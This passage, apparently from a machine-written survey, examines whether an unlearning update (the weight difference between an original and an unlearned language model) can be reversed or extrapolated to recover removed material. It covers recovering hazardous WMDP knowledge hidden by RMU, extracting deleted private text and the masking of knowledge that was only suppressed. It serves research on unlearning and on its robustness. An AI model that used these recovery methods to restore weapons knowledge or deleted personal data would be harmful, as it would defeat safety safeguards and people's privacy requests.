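# Reversing Unlearning Updates: Whether the Weight Difference Between an Original and an Unlearned Language Model Gives Back What Was Removed

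## Unlearning updates, task vectors and who holds which weights

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next word. Unlearning changes these weights, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the unlearning update. People can store and publish this update like any other set of weights, and they can double it, flip its sign or add it to a different model. Because the update is the exact difference between a model that showed some knowledge and one that no longer does, it may also be a way to get that knowledge back.

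How much that matters depends on what the developer wanted to remove. The early motive was privacy law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and copyright suits soon added another. Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by what counts as a leak. Revealing a patient's diagnosis breaches privacy in any wording, whereas copyright protects wording but not facts, so for copyright the developer mainly has to prevent verbatim output. A court might order a developer to remove one book from a model, and Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, point out that retraining without that book would cost far too much. A newer aim is to remove hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to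 remove what would help someone attack with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, because users can get around a model's refusals but can't extract knowledge it doesn't have.

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which behaviour should stay the same. Exact unlearning means training a new model on the retain set alone. Training involves chance (the order of the data, the starting weights), so the formal definition compares distributions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when the models it produces follow the same distribution as models retrained without the forget set. Approximate unlearning only has to come within some tolerance of that distribution, under a chosen distance measure. Nobody retrains a large model for every deletion request, so nearly all practical work is approximate and uses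 a short extra round of training to lower the model's performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set.

Yoon and colleagues also complain that much published unlearning work does not aim at this target. It trains the model to refuse, or makes certain answers unlikely, and then counts the missing answers as success. This is usually called suppression, meaning that the model no longer produces the knowledge but its weights still hold it. They cite work in which a little further training, or just rounding the weights to fewer bits, brought back supposedly forgotten material. Neither method needs the update, so when knowledge is recovered with the help of an update, it is hard to tell whether it came from the update or was still in the unlearned model.

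### The line through the two models

Write θ0 for the weights of the original model and θu for those of the unlearned model. The unlearning update is

Δ = θu − θ0

and every model of the form θ0 + sΔ, for some number s, lies on a straight line through the two. At s = 1 it is the unlearned model and at s = 0 the original. Take a single weight that unlearning moved from 0.50 to 0.47. Its entry in Δ is −0.03, halfway along the line it stands at 0.485, and at s = −1 it stands at 0.53, past the original and as far from it as the unlearned value is on the other side. Going from s = 1 back to s = 0 is reversal. Going on into negative s is extrapolation. One can also extrapolate with outputs instead of weights, by running both models on the same prompt and exaggerating the difference between their next-word probabilities.

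Training produced only two points on this line. A neural network's output is highly nonlinear in its weights, so there is no general reason to expect sensible text from a model at s = −1, or even at s = 0.5. Experiments have found that such models often do produce sensible text, which is the main reason people expect an unlearning update to be useful for more than plain reversal.

### Task vectors

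The finding comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They took a pretrained model, fine-tuned it on some task (that is, trained it further on that task's data), and subtracted the old weights from the new. They called the result a task vector, τ = θft − θpre, and treated it as a direction along which to move a model:

θnew = θ + λτ

Here λ is a scale that they chose based on performance on held-out data. Adding the vectors of two image-classification tasks gave one model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised ones. θ can be any model with the same architecture as the one the vector came from. In one experiment they found 427 compatible checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that other people had uploaded to a public repository, and tried adding each one's vector to their own fine-tuned language models. The best additions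 raised average accuracy slightly, from 78.1% to 78.6%.

Negation is the task-vector operation relevant to unlearning. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, on highly toxic internet comments, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the pretrained model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8% of a thousand samples. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither measure, so the effect depended on the task vector's direction. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the toxic text wrong, reduced toxic outputs to zero but made the model unusable, with perplexity above ten billion.

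Unlearning by task vector is the same recipe with the forget set as the task, and it starts, oddly enough, by teaching the model more of what it should forget. Dou and colleagues write it out for copyrighted books. They train the original model further on the book to get θft, take the difference θft − θ0, and subtract this difference from the original:

θu = θ0 − (θft − θ0)

Subtracting θ0 from both sides gives the unlearning update, Δ = −(θft − θ0) = −τ, which is the negative of the weight change from learning the forget set. With a scale λ, the update is −λτ.

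For this method, the line past the original model passes exactly through θft, the model with extra training on the forget set, at s = −1/λ. In the GPT-2 experiment, θft produced toxic text 57% of the time, about twelve times the original's rate. Anyone with the detoxified model and its update could have computed θft. An update can therefore contain more of the unwanted material than the original model displayed, at least when the developer made the update by training a model on that material.

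Small changes to the recipe break this result. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) seeks a cleaner forget vector by computing it from an earlier model that had seen neither the forget set nor the retain set, then subtracts it from a later model trained on both. As a result, s = −1 gives a model nobody trained, in which the forget set's contribution is roughly doubled. The method also multiplies each entry of the vector by its own factor between 0 and 1, to spare the parameters that matter for the retain set, and after that no single value of s recovers the fine-tuned model. For methods that never build a forget vector, no negative value of s is known in advance to recover a fine-tuned model, so the effect of negative values has to be found by experiment.

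Negation is somewhat less effective at making a language model forget particular texts than the 2022 results suggest. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied it to a model that had learned a set of news articles. The model's score for verbatim recall of the articles fell only from 58.4 to 57.2, compared with 20.8 for a model that had never seen them, and its score on questions about their content rose from 63.9 to 66.2. The paper's introduction lists task vectors among the especially effective methods, but its table of results does not support this. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) reports similar results for character roles that two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models had learned. Negation did little to suppress the roles it was meant to remove and did some damage to the others.

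Tuning may be part of the trouble. Ilharco and colleagues searched for a good λ, while the two later tests fixed it at 1. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) found that fine-tuning settings alone could move an image model's accuracy on the forget or retain set by up to 15 percentage points. Work on reversal should first check that the unlearned model lost something, because a model whose recitation score fell only from 58.4 to 57.2 has almost nothing to restore.

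### Whoever has the update and the unlearned model has the original

Rearranging the definition of Δ gives

θu − Δ = θ0

This is subtraction, and apart from rounding error in the stored numbers it holds for every unlearning method, exact retraining included. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) even defines negation this way, as the fine-tuned weights minus the task vector, which simply gives back the pretrained model. (Ilharco and colleagues subtract from the pretrained model and so go past it. Readers of this literature have to check which of the two a paper means.)

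*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents the same subtraction as an advantage of its method, low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W0 and learns a change to it as the product BA of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns and a rank of 4 (the width of the thin matrix), that means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. For GPT-3, the file to store, known as an adapter, shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing W0 + BA, and Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W0 when it is time to switch tasks. If the adapter was trained to make a model forget, the same subtraction reverses the unlearning.

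What a given person can do, then, depends on which files they have.

| What the observer holds | What the observer can compute | What the observer cannot compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model only | Outputs of θu, and whatever further training of θu brings out | θ0, Δ and the rest of the line |
| Base model plus adapter, where the base is θ0 and the adapter is Δ | θu by adding the adapter; every other point on the line | Nothing on the line; θ0 needs no computing |
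| Unlearned model plus difference file | θ0 as θu − Δ; every other point on the line | Nothing on the line |
| Both checkpoints, released in turn | Δ as θu − θ0; every other point on the line | Nothing on the line |
| Difference file alone | The size and structure of Δ, layer by layer; the sum of Δ and some other model of the same architecture | θ0 and θu, unless one of them is public |

Any two of θ0, θu and Δ determine the third, so an observer in any of the three middle rows can do the same things, including running both models side by side and comparing their outputs. The rows differ in how a developer ends up in each situation.

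Developers may train unlearning as an adapter simply to save compute. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), for example, trains its unlearning as LoRA adapters on models of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. If a developer ships such an adapter separately, on top of the original model, a user can undo the unlearning by not loading it. But whether this recovers the removed data depends on which weights the adapter modifies. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model on private records, unlearns some of them, and publishes a single adapter containing the full change from the public model to the unlearned one. Subtracting that adapter only gives back the public model, which was never trained on the records.

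If a developer releases a model, receives a deletion request and releases a corrected version, anyone who kept the old download has both checkpoints, even though no one decided to publish the difference. Exact unlearning does not prevent this because it does not change copies people have already downloaded. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) studies this situation, with one model from before exact unlearning and one from after. Deletion requests also arrive one after another, and a developer often cannot batch them because, according to Lee and colleagues, the GDPR allows about thirty days for each. Dou and colleagues removed ten books from an 8-billion-parameter model one at a time, starting each step from the result of the last. If they had released every version, the difference between consecutive releases would have been the vector for one book.

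A difference file can be harmless on its own. If the original is a popular open model, however, anyone with the file can download the original too, which puts them in the position described in the rows above. At the other extreme, Li and colleagues had in mind an arrangement for hazardous knowledge in which no outsider has weights to subtract. A company keeps all the weights on its own servers, gives the public access to the unlearned model and lets vetted researchers query the unrestricted one.

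For the three middle rows, subtracting the full update restores the knowledge by simple arithmetic, so an experiment that reports full recovery this way adds no new evidence. The open questions are whether extrapolation brings out more than the original model showed, how much a fragment of the update restores, whether the update restores anything in a related model that its owner unlearned separately, and whether someone can read private records from the update itself. We can use "added leakage" to mean whatever an observer learns from the update beyond what the original model alone would reveal.

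Singular value decomposition can split an update into fragments. It factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the amounts of stretch are the singular values. Keeping only the largest few singular values gives the closest possible matrix of that lower rank. For an update, the decomposition shows how many directions the change uses in each layer (for a LoRA adapter, never more than its rank) and lets an experimenter subtract the strongest directions while leaving the rest in place.

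### The tests

Most of the evidence on these questions consists of scores on a few benchmarks, and the scores do not all mean the same thing.

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text reappears in the model's output in the same order, allowing gaps. It belongs to a family of measures that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed for grading automatic summaries against human ones. The score depends on shared phrasing, so a wrong answer in the expected sentence pattern still earns points.

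*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Experimenters train a model on all 200 and then make it forget 2, 10 or 20. Because the authors are invented, a model trained only on the remaining ones has learned nothing about the forgotten ones. The benchmark's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for whether the unlearned model differs detectably from that model. The test compares the probability each model assigns to false answers relative to a paraphrase of the true one. A high p-value is good because it means the test did not distinguish the two models. Many papers instead report ROUGE-L on the forgotten authors, where the range between original and unlearned models is narrow. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, a small model scored 0.566 before exact unlearning and 0.437 after it.

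MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model continues passages word for word, whether it answers questions about them, and whether an outsider can detect that they were in the training data. Its other three criteria, which concern the developer, are whether the model remains useful in general and whether the unlearning method works on large forget sets and repeated requests.

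WMDP is a set of four-choice questions written by specialists. The questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out the dangerous details. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions. Later work uses 3,668, which *TULIP* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing scores 25%, and a successfully unlearned model's score should fall close to that.

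MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a general exam in the same multiple-choice format. It covers 57 subjects and has an estimated expert score of about 90%. Unlearning papers use it as a control to check whether the model lost more than intended.

Interpreting a reversal result requires two reference points, the original model and a model that never saw the forget set. On the MUSE news test, their verbatim recall scores are 58.4 and 20.8. A reversed model that climbs from 20.8 back towards 58.4 is recovering what the original would have recited anyway, and only a score above 58.4 is added leakage. WMDP has no lower reference point, because it does not tie its questions to a defined part of a model's training data and comes with no model retrained without that part. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures suppression of a capability. A model can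 therefore score low on WMDP while its weights still hold everything, and the score alone does not show which of the two possible sources produced a rise after reversal.

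## Three views of what an unlearning update gives away

Researchers disagree about what an unlearning update contains, and therefore about whether publishing one is harmful. Some treat it as a record of the removed data that an observer can learn to read. Others treat it as a mask over knowledge the model still has. A third group sees a mixture of forgetting, repair and damage that yields little when reversed. Everyone accepts that subtracting the update from the unlearned weights restores the original model (θu − Δ = θ0), so the dispute is about the update's other uses. Few papers hold only one of these views, and several include good arguments against the view they favor.

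### The update as a record

The gradient of the loss on a training example is a list with one number per weight. It points in the direction that makes the model worse at that example fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient, and gradient ascent moves them along it. If a developer unlearns a single example z with one ascent step of size β, the update is

Δ = β∇ℓ(z; θ0)

where ℓ is the loss. Anyone holding Δ then has the gradient of the removed example, up to scale. For a language model that means billions of numbers computed from perhaps a few hundred words. Researchers had already learned to reconstruct training examples from gradients in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending gradients, instead of their data, to a central server that combines them.

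*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) argues that approximate unlearning generally comes close to this simple case. Developers keep the update small so that the model stays useful, and the smaller the update, the better the gradient at θ0 describes it. The paper's evidence comes from image classifiers, but the reasoning applies to any network trained with gradients.

The record view also covers exact unlearning, which involves no ascent step. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (an earlier title of *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), point out that the original and retrained models differ only in whether their training data included the forget set. Where their next-word predictions differ, the forget set is the likely reason. The original model alone doesn't show which of its many training texts someone later asked to have removed. Wu and colleagues found that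 comparing the two models' outputs extracted more of the removed text than using the original by itself, which is why they say that unlearning can increase leakage.

Their attacker already knows how each passage begins. *TRACE* (2026) drops that assumption for approximate unlearning and starts from the embedding layer, which has one row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). A row gets no gradient if its token never occurs in the text used for unlearning, so the rows that changed identify tokens that do occur there. To put these tokens in order, the method searches for sequences that are much more probable under the original model than under the unlearned one.

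Better unlearning would not obviously help, because a regulator who wants proof of deletion needs a measurable difference between how the original and unlearned models treat the deleted text. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) concedes that if outsiders can measure this difference, one large enough to prove deletion is also large enough to reveal which texts were in the forget set.

### The update as a mask

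Training makes whatever changes lower its loss, and hiding knowledge is often easier than erasing it. The best-studied case is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and predicting a word. It pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one large random vector and keeps those for ordinary text where they were.

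The developer draws that vector before training starts, so it can't contain any information about biology. On the mask view, the update has to encode how to recognise the topic and how to disrupt the model when it comes up, but it doesn't need to contain the answers. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, described the effect as flooding the model with "junk" and recovered a good part of the lost WMDP score by blocking that junk.

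If this view is right, reversing the update recovers only knowledge the original model had. Publishing the update then leaks nothing more if the original is already public, and keeping it secret protects little, because a capable attacker can recover the knowledge from the unlearned model alone. The fault then lies with the unlearning method. Yoon and colleagues' list of techniques wrongly called unlearning includes a limiting case, in which the developer puts a filter or router around an unchanged model. In that case Δ is zero and all the knowledge is still in the weights.

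*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a geometric version of the argument. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations. Unlearning mainly changes these directions and has little effect on the many minor ones. A little further training restores the dominant directions first.

Some of the evidence for the mask view also complicates it. Arditi and Chughtai did not recover everything, and they divide RMU's effect into a shallow part and a deeper one. They guess that in the deeper part, RMU makes neurons that used to contribute to the right answer write junk instead, so their old contribution is gone from the unlearned model. Preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive. The mask is also not usually a simple refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked at models unlearned by six methods and could isolate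 a clean refusal direction in only one of them. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests that involve training put substantial new information into the model, so a model that answers correctly afterwards may have just learned the answer.

### The update as a mixture

Most unlearning methods train on forget and retain text together. Maheri and colleagues write the resulting update, to a first approximation, as

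Δ ≈ −η(g_r − αg_f)

Here g_f is the gradient on a forget example, g_r is the average gradient on a batch of retain examples, η is the step size, and α is the weight on forgetting. They concede that reconstructing the forgotten example directly from this sum works badly, and their attack has to filter out the retain part first.

A real run takes many steps and recomputes the gradients at each new position. The update keeps only the net displacement, much as a straight line on a map between two towns omits the bends in the road. It also includes damage. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, take a finished update and look for a replacement T that minimises

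‖T − Δ‖² + λ‖XT‖²

where X holds a layer's inputs on a sample of retain text. The first term keeps T close to the original update, and the second penalises any effect on text the model should still handle. After they rescaled T to forget as much as before, the models generally kept more of their other abilities. Part of the original update had been doing harm that the forgetting did not need.

It is also doubtful that gradient ascent reverses training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says it does not, because the result of training depends on the path taken. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves a version of this for a simple linear model. If two such models are trained on the same data in different orders and then undergo the same ascent, their behaviour diverges exponentially with the number of steps. They therefore can't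 both end up near the retrained model, and each update partly reflects the order in which its model saw the data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of ascent to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. When examples in the two sets resemble each other, changing the model's behaviour on one set also changes it on the other, and ascent can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was originally.

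Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, add that the loss being maximised has no upper limit. If training pushes it too high, the model collapses and gives nearly the same token whatever the prompt. Much of the update from such a run reflects the collapse.

The effect of even a well-behaved update may not grow evenly along the line between the two models. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) evaluated models at points between s = 0 and s = 1. The models behaved like the original for much of the way before strong forgetting set in, and verbatim recall dropped before knowledge of the content did. Subtracting half of an update may therefore restore much more or much less than half of what it removed, and a trend measured between the two models is a poor guide to how models behave past the original.

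*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that reversal fails. Its method shifts the activations for forget-set prompts by a fixed vector, into a region where the model states that it cannot answer. Shen and colleagues gave an attacker the exact vector and the layers involved, and report that subtracting the vector from the activations recovered almost nothing. They suggest that the region for "I can't answer" is broad, while the region for a particular fact, such as the date of a contract, is narrow. Training never hits its target exactly, so subtracting the vector gives activations close to the old ones, but not close enough to recover the date.

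This is a claim about activations. An attacker with the weight difference does not have to aim at anything and gets the original back exactly. (Shen and colleagues know this, and merge LUNAR's changes into the model when they train them as an adapter, so that nobody can simply remove the file.)

The mixture view is a better argument against treating Δ as a clean gradient than for thinking that Δ hides what was removed. Zhang and colleagues separated out much of the damage using roughly 3% of TOFU's retain set, and an attacker with similar text might do the same. Huang and colleagues replace ascent with a method that trains the model on the forget set and then extrapolates away from the result. They argue that this works because a well-trained language model is approximately linear near its current weights. In the method's basic form, the line from the unlearned model through the original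 continues to a model that memorised the forget set, as it does for task vectors.

### Each view fits some methods and some observers

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single gradient ascent step unlearns an example in linear models and small networks. The record view is literally true of that method, since the update is the example's gradient. The record view also fits task-vector negation. The mask view explains RMU better, and the mixture view better explains the update from a long ascent run that badly damaged the model.

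The papers' results depend partly on which unlearning methods they test. *TRACE* excludes suppression methods as out of scope and tests six methods that use gradient training on the forget text. RMU changes only certain weight matrices inside the model, not the embedding rows, so the word list that *TRACE* starts from would be empty for an RMU update.

What someone can recover depends as much on what they have access to. With only the unlearned model, they can recover only information that the update hid but left in the model. Anyone who saved the outputs of both models can make Wu and colleagues' comparison without access to the weights.

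### Five questions that divide the views

1. What does the sign of the update mean? If Δ points away from the forget set, then −Δ points towards it, and a step past the original is extra study of the removed material. This holds by construction for task-vector negation and roughly for a short ascent run. With RMU, −Δ points away from a random vector, and there is no obvious reason for the model to know more biology in that direction.

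2. Does extrapolation add anything? On the record view, going past the original, in weights or in output probabilities, should bring out text that the original would not have produced. On the mask view the score should peak at the original, and on the mixture view the model should start to break down.

3. Where does the knowledge sit? If someone can recover it from the unlearned model without the update, the update was not the source. The two sources don't exclude each other, and Arditi and Chughtai's split between shallow and deep suggests that one method can leave some knowledge in place and displace the rest. An experiment here has to avoid teaching the model the answers, which is Feng and colleagues' objection.

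4. Does the direction work on other models? A mask might have a common shape, so that removing it from a second model brings out whatever that model still knows. A mixture tied to one model's training history should transfer badly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers a hint in favour of the mask. It takes the difference in activations between an original model and one trained to forget a set of reshuffled authors, then uses this difference to recover facts from a model that had unlearned something else. The difference was not built from those facts, so they must have been in the second model. Nobody can infer from this that weight differences behave the same way.

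5. What counts as a leak when the original is already public? For hazardous knowledge the answer may be almost nothing, since anyone can download the model that has it, and everyone knows what the developer tried to remove. Privacy is different. A public model may contain a patient's record among millions of others, and the update can show that this patient asked for deletion, or make the record easier to extract. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a gain for images, where the pair of models allowed better reconstruction than the original alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning guarantee should hold even against someone who kept the earlier model. A holder of the mask view would answer that no later update can take back what the first release already disclosed.

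## What reversing the update does under different unlearning methods

Part of the dispute over the update's sign comes down to calculus. Every unlearning method has an objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers to make the model forget, and the objective decides which way Δ points. Let L_f be the average loss on the forget set, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true text. Let g_f be the gradient of L_f at the original model and H_f its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Near the original,

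L_f(θ0 + sΔ) ≈ L_f(θ0) + s g_f·Δ + ½ s² ΔᵀH_fΔ

The term with s changes sign at the original model. If it raises the loss toward the unlearned model, it lowers the loss in the opposite direction, and a model there should know the forget set better than the original did. The term with s² has the same value at s = −1 as at s = 1. When forgetting comes mainly from that term, the update has damaged the model, and moving the same distance from the original in the opposite direction does about as much damage.

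### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent maximises L_f. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an approximate way of undoing the original training on the forget set. One step of size η gives Δ = ηg_f, so the term with s equals sη‖g_f‖², which is negative when s is negative. The reversed step, −ηg_f, is the step that ordinary training would take to learn the forget set.

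Developers often train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Its first step is close to η times the sign of each entry of g_f. The dot product of that step with g_f is about η times the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is still positive, so reversing the step still lowers the forget loss.

For example, suppose a model is choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Its logit, the raw score it converts into a probability, is 1 in favour of the right answer, which gives that answer a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the loss with respect to this logit has size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. With a step size of 8, one ascent step lowers the logit by 2.15, to −1.15, and the probability falls to 0.24. Applying the negated step to the original model raises the logit to 3.15 and the probability to 0.96.

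The gain (0.23) is less than half the loss (0.49) because a probability can't exceed 1. On TOFU there is almost no room for a gain. Huang and colleagues report that their original Llama2-7B model already scored 0.985 out of 1 on ROUGE-L for the forgotten authors, so an experiment on that model could miss a real strengthening of the memory.

Longer runs are less symmetrical. Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds, but ascent keeps taking large steps long after the model has forgotten, because the gradient grows towards 1 and stays there as the right answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse that long ascent runs cause to these large steps. In a simple logistic model, they prove that the distance from the original grows in proportion to the number of steps.

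Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their remedy. It minimises

(2/β) · average of log(1 + (π_θ/π_0)^β)

where π_θ and π_0 are the probabilities that the current and original models give a forget-set answer, and β is a positive constant. The gradient is the gradient-ascent one, with each example multiplied by a weight

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_0^β)

At the original model, the two probabilities are equal and W is 1, so the first NPO step is a gradient ascent step. As an answer becomes less likely, W shrinks towards zero, and in the same logistic model the distance from the original grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With β = 1, the logit in the illustration changes as follows.

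| Step | Gradient ascent | NPO | Ordinary training on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2.15 | −2.15 | +2.15 |
| Second | −6.08 | −3.01 | +0.33 |
| Third | −7.99 | −0.33 | +0.24 |
| Total | −16.2 | −5.5 | +2.7 |

Negating the ascent update would raise the logit by 16.2, six times what three steps of ordinary training would have added. Negating the NPO update would raise it by twice what ordinary training would have added. The excess is harmless when the model is one number. In a language model, the same weights serve many topics, and a step several times too long may reach a region where the approximation no longer holds and the text becomes incoherent. Reversal should therefore work best on short updates. These may also be the updates developers release, since gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply.

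Under NPO, an example soon stops contributing to the update if the model forgets it quickly, but keeps a weight near 1 while the model retains it. The finished update therefore also contains more of the gradients of the examples that were hardest to forget, and applying its negation would train the model most strongly on those examples.

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a negated unlearning update points towards memorisation. Starting from the same original model, they trained one copy to memorise the forget set and another to forget it with NPO. The two updates pointed in almost opposite directions, which is unlikely to be chance because unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions would be close to perpendicular. However, they did not build the model that the negated NPO update would give, and two updates can point roughly the same way but differ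 in the details that determine a particular answer.

### Ascent with a retain term

Most developers combine gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set, minimising the retain loss minus the forget loss, L_r − L_f. Negating one such step gives descent on the forget set and ascent on the retain set. The forget loss falls as long as the squared length of the forget gradient, g_f, exceeds its dot product with the retain gradient, g_r.

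If the original fits the retain set well, g_r starts close to zero, and the first step is almost pure ascent. That step disturbs the retain set and creates a retain gradient of about ηH_r g_f, where H_r is the retain loss's matrix of second derivatives. The second step then corrects part of the disturbance. Ignoring any change in g_f, the update after two steps is

Δ ≈ 2ηg_f − η²H_r g_f

The second part shrinks the update in directions where a change would affect the loss on the retain text. Negating Δ gives a step towards learning the forget set, shrunk in the same directions. When g_r is near zero, the retain loss changes mainly through its s² term, which is the same at s and −s. An update that leaves the model's other abilities intact at s = 1 should therefore leave them mostly intact at s = −1. By protecting those abilities, the developer would also make the reversed update more usable.

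Unlearning methods do not always preserve the model's other knowledge. In Huang and colleagues' results on the MUSE news articles, gradient ascent alone reduced verbatim recall to zero, as well as scores on questions about both the forgotten articles and those the model was supposed to keep. Adding a retain term raised the score on the articles to keep to 27.3, compared with 55.2 for the original model. NPO without a retain term also scored zero on all three tests. Zhang and colleagues found that on TOFU, adding a retain loss to NPO improved both forgetting and general performance, up to a point. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO changes the facts in them. If so, both the update and its reversal would mainly affect the facts.

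### Exact retraining

Retraining has no forgetting objective, because the developer simply minimises the loss on the retain set. A standard approximation, the influence function, estimates how far the best weights move when part of the data disappears. For this calculation, let L_r and L_f be total losses instead of averages. The original is at a minimum of L_r + L_f, so the two gradients cancel there and the retain gradient equals −g_f. The retrained model is at a minimum of L_r alone, where the retain gradient is zero. Expanding that gradient around the original gives 0 ≈ −g_f + H_rΔ, and so

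Δ ≈ H_r⁻¹ g_f

Newton's method finds a minimum by dividing the slope by the curvature. The reversed update, −H_r⁻¹g_f, is a Newton step towards fitting the forget set, except that the curvature comes from the retain set, so it moves furthest in directions that the retain text hardly constrains. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier unlearning methods that used Newton updates on smaller models, but say the necessary matrix is infeasible to compute for language models. Someone with both checkpoints doesn't need to compute it, because subtracting one from the other gives Δ directly.

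This derivation requires both models to be near the same minimum. If the developer retrains from new random weights, much of Δ may reflect the difference in starting weights. TOFU and MUSE are easier cases because each benchmark's original and retrained models are fine-tuned from the same base model.

For that situation, Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, work out the result without assuming small changes in the data. They assume instead that the model's logits change in proportion to its weights. Suppose fine-tuning moves the base model θb by τ, and let P_rτ be the part of τ that training on the retain set alone would have produced. The retrained model is then θb + P_rτ, and

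Δ = −(τ − P_rτ)

At s = −1, the retain part is unchanged and the part specific to the forget set appears twice. Under this assumption, every model on the line gives the same outputs on the retain set. On forget text, the logit difference between the original and retrained models doubles, which links weight extrapolation to the output extrapolation in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

Luong and Chen also tested how well the proportional picture fits a real model with a billion parameters. They moved its weights halfway back to the base, trained it briefly on the retain set and extrapolated the resulting change to estimate the retrained model. On the forget set, the estimate showed a fall of 1.9 nats per token (a nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability), about 80% of the true gap of 2.45. But the same procedure raised the probability of text about authors the model had never seen by 0.96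 nats, apparently because the smaller weights made it less overconfident overall. Their method, SHIFT, therefore uses the extrapolated predictions only as training targets on the forget set. Across the TOFU settings, it ended on average 3.7 times closer to the retrained model than the next-best method. These results suggest that extrapolation can carry real information about the forget set but also changes predictions on unrelated text.

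### RMU

RMU works on hidden states, the activations at a chosen layer. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) writes its objective as the sum of two penalties:

average of ‖h_θ(x_f) − cu‖² + α_r · average of ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_θ0(x_r)‖²

Here h_θ(x) is the current model's hidden state for a text x, and x_f and x_r are forget and retain texts. The unit vector u has a random direction fixed before training, c sets how far to push along that direction, and α_r sets the importance of the retain penalty. The formula has no term for predicting the next word.

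*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) checked whether the hidden states reach the target direction u. With a large c, the hidden states for forget texts aligned almost perfectly with u, but this also lowered the model's general ability, as measured by MMLU.

Assume now that the hidden state changes roughly in proportion to the weights. It starts at h and ends near cu, so at position s it is

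h + s(cu − h)

and at s = −1 it is 2h − cu. For an illustration, take h = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and c = 6, where the first coordinate stands for what the model knows about the text and the second for the random direction. The unlearned model has (0, 6). The model at s = −1 has (2, −6).

The first coordinate has doubled, but this doesn't make the memory stronger, for two reasons. Doubling h also doubles the evidence for wrong answers, so the order of the answers stays the same. The random part is also three times as large as the useful part. Many language models rescale hidden states to a standard length before passing them on, so the next layer would receive about (0.32, −0.95) instead of the original (1, 0). A smaller step doesn't help either. After rescaling, the useful coordinate is 0.88 at s = −0.1 and 0.83 at s = 0.1, and it reaches 1 only at the original.

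On this reasoning, a WMDP score should be highest at or near the original model and fall in both directions from there. A small gain at some negative s is still possible, because the assumption of proportionality is doubtful for large c and the random direction might overlap with something useful by chance. Such a gain would need an explanation other than the update containing the answers. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that some neurons write junk in place of their old contribution. This does not change the prediction much, since reversal would give twice the old contribution minus the junk.

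### Redirection to refusal

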